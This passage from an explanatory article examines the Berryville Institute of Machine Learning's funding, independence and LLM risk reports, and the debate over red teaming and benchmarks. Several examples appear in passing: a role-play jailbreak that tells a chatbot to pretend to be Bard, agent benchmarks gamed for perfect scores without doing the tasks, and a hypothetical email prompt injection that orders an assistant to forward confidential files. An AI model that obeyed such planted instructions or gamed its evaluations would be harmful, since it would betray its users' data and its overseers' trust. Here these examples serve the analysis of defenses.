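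Secondary listings date the grant to January 2021, but Open Philanthropy's undated description presents the research as future work: building a taxonomy of known attacks, exploring a hypothesis about representation and risk, and performing an architectural risk analysis. BIML had published the taxonomy and the hypothesis in 2019 and the risk analysis in January 2020. The description probably comes from an older proposal, and the listings probably record a later step, such as the payment or the announcement. If BIML received the money in 2021, it paid for work that was mostly finished or for whatever came next. Apart from updates to the bibliography, the only new item on BIML's results page between January 2020 and January 2024 is the video series *BIML in the Barn*.

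Most US charities report their income, spending and executive pay in an annual return, Form 990, but those that normally take in $50,000 or less can file a short notice with almost no financial detail. Public sources don't readily show a return for BIML, so its budget and salaries are unknown. It is also unknown whether McGraw covers some of the costs himself. The grant might pay one experienced machine learning engineer for a year. Since Figueroa was working at BIML full-time by 2024, either the institute has had other money or he works for very little.

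### How independent is the institute?

McGraw calls himself a "fiercely independent participant in the software security conversation", and one of his posts, which PulseAugur carried, describes BIML as completely independent. In 2024 he told Farrow that he was officially retired. He had retired from a salaried job but was still active in the security business, and his CV lists him on the advisory boards of seven companies at some point that year.

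These are the posts closest to BIML's work or to security more generally, with dates from McGraw's CV:

| Company | Business | McGraw's advisory role |
|---|---|---|
| Irius Risk | Threat modeling software | Chair, 2020–2024 |
| Protopia AI | Protecting data used by AI | Chair, 2022–2023 |
| Legit Security | Securing the software development process | Chair, 2022–2026 |
| Red Sift | Stopping phishing and impersonation | Chair, 2022–2026 |
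| CalypsoAI | Securing companies' use of AI | Chair, 2023–2024 |
| Vaultree | Encrypting data while it is in use | Member since 2024 |
| Starseer | Observing and intervening inside neural networks | Member since 2026 |

Some of the ties outlast the posts. McGraw's website lists Protopia AI and Red Sift among his active investments, though he has left both boards. (It also still lists him as chair at Legit Security, which his CV says ended in 2026.)

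BIML has a possible conflict of interest because it publishes reports on the risks of AI systems while its chief executive advises and invests in companies that could sell more if their customers worried about those risks. Irius Risk sells software for the design reviews that BIML recommends, and Starseer sells a way to look inside large AI models, which BIML complains are opaque. Starseer's Tim Schulz was the guest on the podcast that BIML produces in June 2026, at most a few months after McGraw joined Starseer's board.

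There is no evidence that any of these companies influenced BIML's conclusions, and the dates make such influence less likely. McGraw was recommending design reviews in 2006, long before Irius Risk appointed him as a chair, and BIML complained about black boxes two years before he joined Starseer. BIML also gives away its major reports, and its main proposal in 2024 was to regulate the companies that build the models, which would not obviously help sell security products.

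McGraw is also open about his advisory posts. When he praised Red Sift's technology to Dennis Fisher on the podcast of the security site Decipher in 2024, he first said that he was advising the company. His speaker biography for a talk on the 2024 report at the NDSS security conference lists CalypsoAI, Irius Risk, Legit and Red Sift. But the biography doesn't list his investments, and the press release for the report mentions none of the advisory posts. The release therefore didn't tell readers that McGraw chaired the advisory board of an AI security company around the time BIML was warning businesses about AI.

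BIML is independent in that no company is known to own it, fund it or approve its reports, but McGraw is less independent than the word "fiercely" suggests. A short statement of interests in each report would solve most of the problem.

### Katie McMahon joins

Three of the four founders wrote the 2024 and 2026 reports with Katie McMahon, who took the place of the fourth, Victor Shepardson. McMahon had been a vice president at Shazam, whose app identifies songs from a few seconds of sound, and president of the voice technology company Native Voice. She holds patents in speech recognition and natural language understanding. McGraw told Farrow that McMahon had worked on sound recognition for 20 years and had "become a local here in Berryville".

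BIML's January 2024 press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), lists McMahon as a founder and omits Shepardson. This is wrong, or at least uses "founder" loosely, since the 2019 article and the 2020 report both list Shepardson but not McMahon. BIML doesn't seem to have explained publicly why Shepardson left.

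### The 2024 report on language models

On January 24, 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT came out, BIML released *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. The paper adapts BIML's generic machine learning system from 2020 to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. It lists 81 risks, up from 78, and again includes a top ten.

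McGraw described to Farrow how such a model learns. First, a developer scrapes an enormous amount of text from the internet and trains a neural network to predict which word comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word. People then provide examples of the answers they want, and more training adjusts the network to produce similar ones. Finally, the developer writes instructions that steer the model during a conversation without changing the network.

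The result is a foundation model, on which other companies build their own products. Those companies usually can't see how the developer chose and cleaned the text or decided that the training was finished. McGraw told Fisher that when the group adapted its nine-component diagram, "four of the components just got put in a black box". The report assigns 23 of the 81 risks to this box. A bank that builds a customer service bot can decide what the bot is allowed to do, but it has to accept the developer's decisions about those 23 risks.

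The bank can't easily avoid this by training its own model. Farrow suggested training one on Virginia law alone, and McGraw replied that every case ever recorded in the state would be a "data puddle", far too small for an LLM. Money is another obstacle, and so is what BIML calls data feudalism, in which big companies stop sharing their large collections of data. McGraw, Figueroa and the security researcher Dan Geer wrote about this for Lawfare in July 2024. Using a free downloadable model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because its developer often keeps the training data secret.

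McGraw's own figures illustrate the secrecy. He told Farrow that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had learned from 1.4 trillion data points, but later in the same interview he gave the same figure for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. He told Fisher that current models had 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion training examples. These figures can't all be right. OpenAI had stopped publishing such numbers, and McGraw said he got his by "fishing around a lot".

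### Recursive pollution

The report's first risk is "recursive pollution", in which a model's output comes back as training data. This is the looping problem of 2020 on a much larger scale. McGraw compares it to a guitarist standing too close to an amplifier, so that the sound feeds back and gets louder. The report, as quoted in Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, advises that these systems "should not eat their own output".

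The loop can do damage even when the output isn't exactly wrong. McGraw explained to Fisher that a model favors what is common in its training data and loses the "tails", the rare cases at either end of a bell curve. Suppose most doctors treat a disease one way, but a few specialists have good reasons to treat an unusual form of it differently. A model will mostly repeat the standard view. If its answers fill the web, the specialists' view becomes even rarer in the next model's training data, and eventually models may not learn it at all.

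McGraw warned that without action soon, there would be too much pollution ever to control. That hasn't happened so far. Developers now deliberately train models on machine-written text after filtering or checking it, and the models have kept improving. Training on such text can still harm models, most of all when developers don't check it and discard the human writing. Losing rare knowledge is also harder to notice than a general decline, so better models don't prove that rare knowledge is safe.

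The second big risk is "data debt". A developer who scrapes the internet also collects what McGraw calls poison, garbage and noise, and there is too much text to check. Cleaning it up later may be difficult or impossible, because the model has already learned from it.

### An ingredient label for models

BIML proposed regulation, a position McGraw admitted to Farrow was "a little bit odd" for him. The report suggests how regulators could manage each of the 23 hidden risks or at least open up the black box. McGraw compared the idea to a food label. Developers would have to disclose what text went into a model and how they fine-tuned it, and customers could then ask why the ingredients included 4chan, a message board notorious for abuse.

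The authors wanted foundation models to be regulated before their uses. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), they argue that the companies that design the models "should be held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world". They call it "folly" to control how people use LLMs without controlling how companies design them.

The case for starting with the developers is strong when the risk is in the training data, because only they can address it, but it is weaker for other risks. The same model can write limericks or recommend drug doses, so a hospital can't decide from a label on the model whether to use it. BIML's top ten risks include using LLMs for tasks they aren't suited to, which is the user's decision.

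A label would also reveal less than McGraw's comparison to a can of food suggests. He conceded to Farrow that knowing where the data came from would give some idea of what the model became, but wouldn't explain how it works. And if the developer can't check trillions of words for poison, a regulator with a list of sources can't either. With the list, a company could still avoid a model trained on material it considered unacceptable, and researchers would know where to start looking after something went wrong.

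EU negotiators had already agreed in December 2023, a month before the report, that developers of general-purpose models would have to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement is similar to BIML's label, but less detailed than the stage-by-stage disclosure McGraw wanted.

### Do language models reason?

McGraw told Farrow that LLMs "are not things that reason" and that there was "no possibility of thought or concepts" in them. He called them predictors that take in a bag of words and return the words most likely to follow.

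This was McGraw's view in 2024, and it has not held up well. By April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was finding previously unknown security holes in ordinary software, which requires something at least very hard to distinguish from reasoning about code. McGraw was right that such models produce text a piece at a time, but that form of output doesn't establish what the network has to compute to produce it.

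Most of the report's argument doesn't depend on the claim. A model that reasons can still have learned from poisoned data, and its customers can't inspect that data. If anything, the hidden risks matter more in a capable model, because people will trust it with more.

### The attack on red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it. In August 2023 the White House backed a public red teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where attendees attacked leading language models. McGraw told Farrow that this made him mad. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said, referring to penetration testing. He told Decipher that the idea of the government red teaming its way out of the problem was the dumbest thing he had ever heard.

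McGraw's reason is the one he gave in 2006 for distrusting canned security tests, that passing them proves very little. That reason is stronger for language models. When a chatbot once refused his request, he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's rival chatbot, and it complied. A developer can block that trick, but there are countless other ways to phrase a request.

McGraw accused the US standards agency NIST of believing that a system is secure once known attacks fail against it. That is unfair to at least one co-author of NIST's report on attacks, Apostol Vassilev, who told Dark Reading in January 2024 that practically all existing defenses were "limited and incomplete" and predicted a cat-and-mouse game with attackers.

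### "No Security Meter for AI"

In a paper published on May 13, 2026, BIML extended the argument from red teaming to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score AI systems. BIML's announcement, *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), calls benchmarks "fundamentally broken". Once a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a model may be trained on them and memorize the answers. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow performance. BIML cites researchers at UC Berkeley who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

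This is good evidence against those eight benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a sound one is impossible, since better grading might fix the problem. BIML's other objection, that "a model that performs well on security tasks is not necessarily a secure model," is harder to address. Mythos is very good at finding holes in other people's software, but an attacker might still be able to trick it into leaking a user's files. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that McGraw made the same point at a meeting of security organizations near Washington in April.

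BIML considers security an emergent property of a whole system. The same model might be harmless in a program that only summarizes text and dangerous in one that can move money. A better benchmark could test a model's resistance to attack directly, but no score for the model alone could cover both cases.

The paper compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. BIML complains that most security people now talk about red teaming and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Software security practitioners later began examining code and designs, and eventually measuring what companies did, as BSIMM does. BIML thinks a similar move will "probably" work for AI. In the meantime, it recommends cleaning up training data and adopting good processes for managing risk.

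Like BSIMM, a survey of AI security practices couldn't show that any of them work. BSIMM also began when companies already had software security programs to observe. If AI security really is where software security was in 1998, there may not be many good practices to count yet, and a survey could end up recording habits that companies have copied from one another. McGraw is also recommending an approach he helped invent.

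The security writer Schneier (2026) called the paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* and reprinted its summary, which gave it a large audience but little scrutiny. McGraw has long known Schneier and sat on the advisory board of his company Counterpane from 2000 to 2006. Purdue University scheduled a talk on the paper for November 11, 2026. The talk's abstract, *No Security Meter for AI* (McGraw, 2026), repeats the summary almost word for word.

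### The case for testing anyway

Some organizations are building security ratings for AI models, although BIML says this can't be done. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced RiskRubric.ai, which gives models security grades from A to F. At launch it covered more than 40 models, each tested with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts. The alliance argues that security chiefs have to decide which models their companies may use while engineers wait for approval, and that without a common standard they have to guess.

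McGraw's old objection applies to a grade based on a couple of hundred attacks, so an A means little. An F is still useful to a security chief choosing between two models this week. BIML's advice to clean up the training data doesn't help someone who didn't train either model.

Other researchers want to repair benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* scores how reliable benchmarks are, using 57 ways they can fail and 196 ways to reduce those failures. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, describes a checklist for checking that a benchmark's design is sound before anyone relies on the results. Both approaches treat contamination and bad grading as engineering problems, which is how BIML treats flaws in machine learning. But a better benchmark for a model still wouldn't test every system that uses the model.

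Vassilev has the most convincing reply. He told Goldman in April 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, so security can't be "solved once and done". He recommends that companies keep attacking their own systems, patch the flaws they find before attackers use them, and prepare to recover quickly from attacks that succeed, so that new exploits become difficult and expensive to find. This looks a lot like penetrate and patch, but Vassilev doesn't claim that a system is secure when a red team fails to break it.

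The disagreement therefore depends on how much design can accomplish. Suppose an AI assistant reads its user's email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. A red team can find wordings that work, and the developer can train the model to ignore them, but other wordings will remain. A designer could instead require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company. The attack would usually fail whatever the wording, though the assistant would be less convenient and a careless user might still click "approve".
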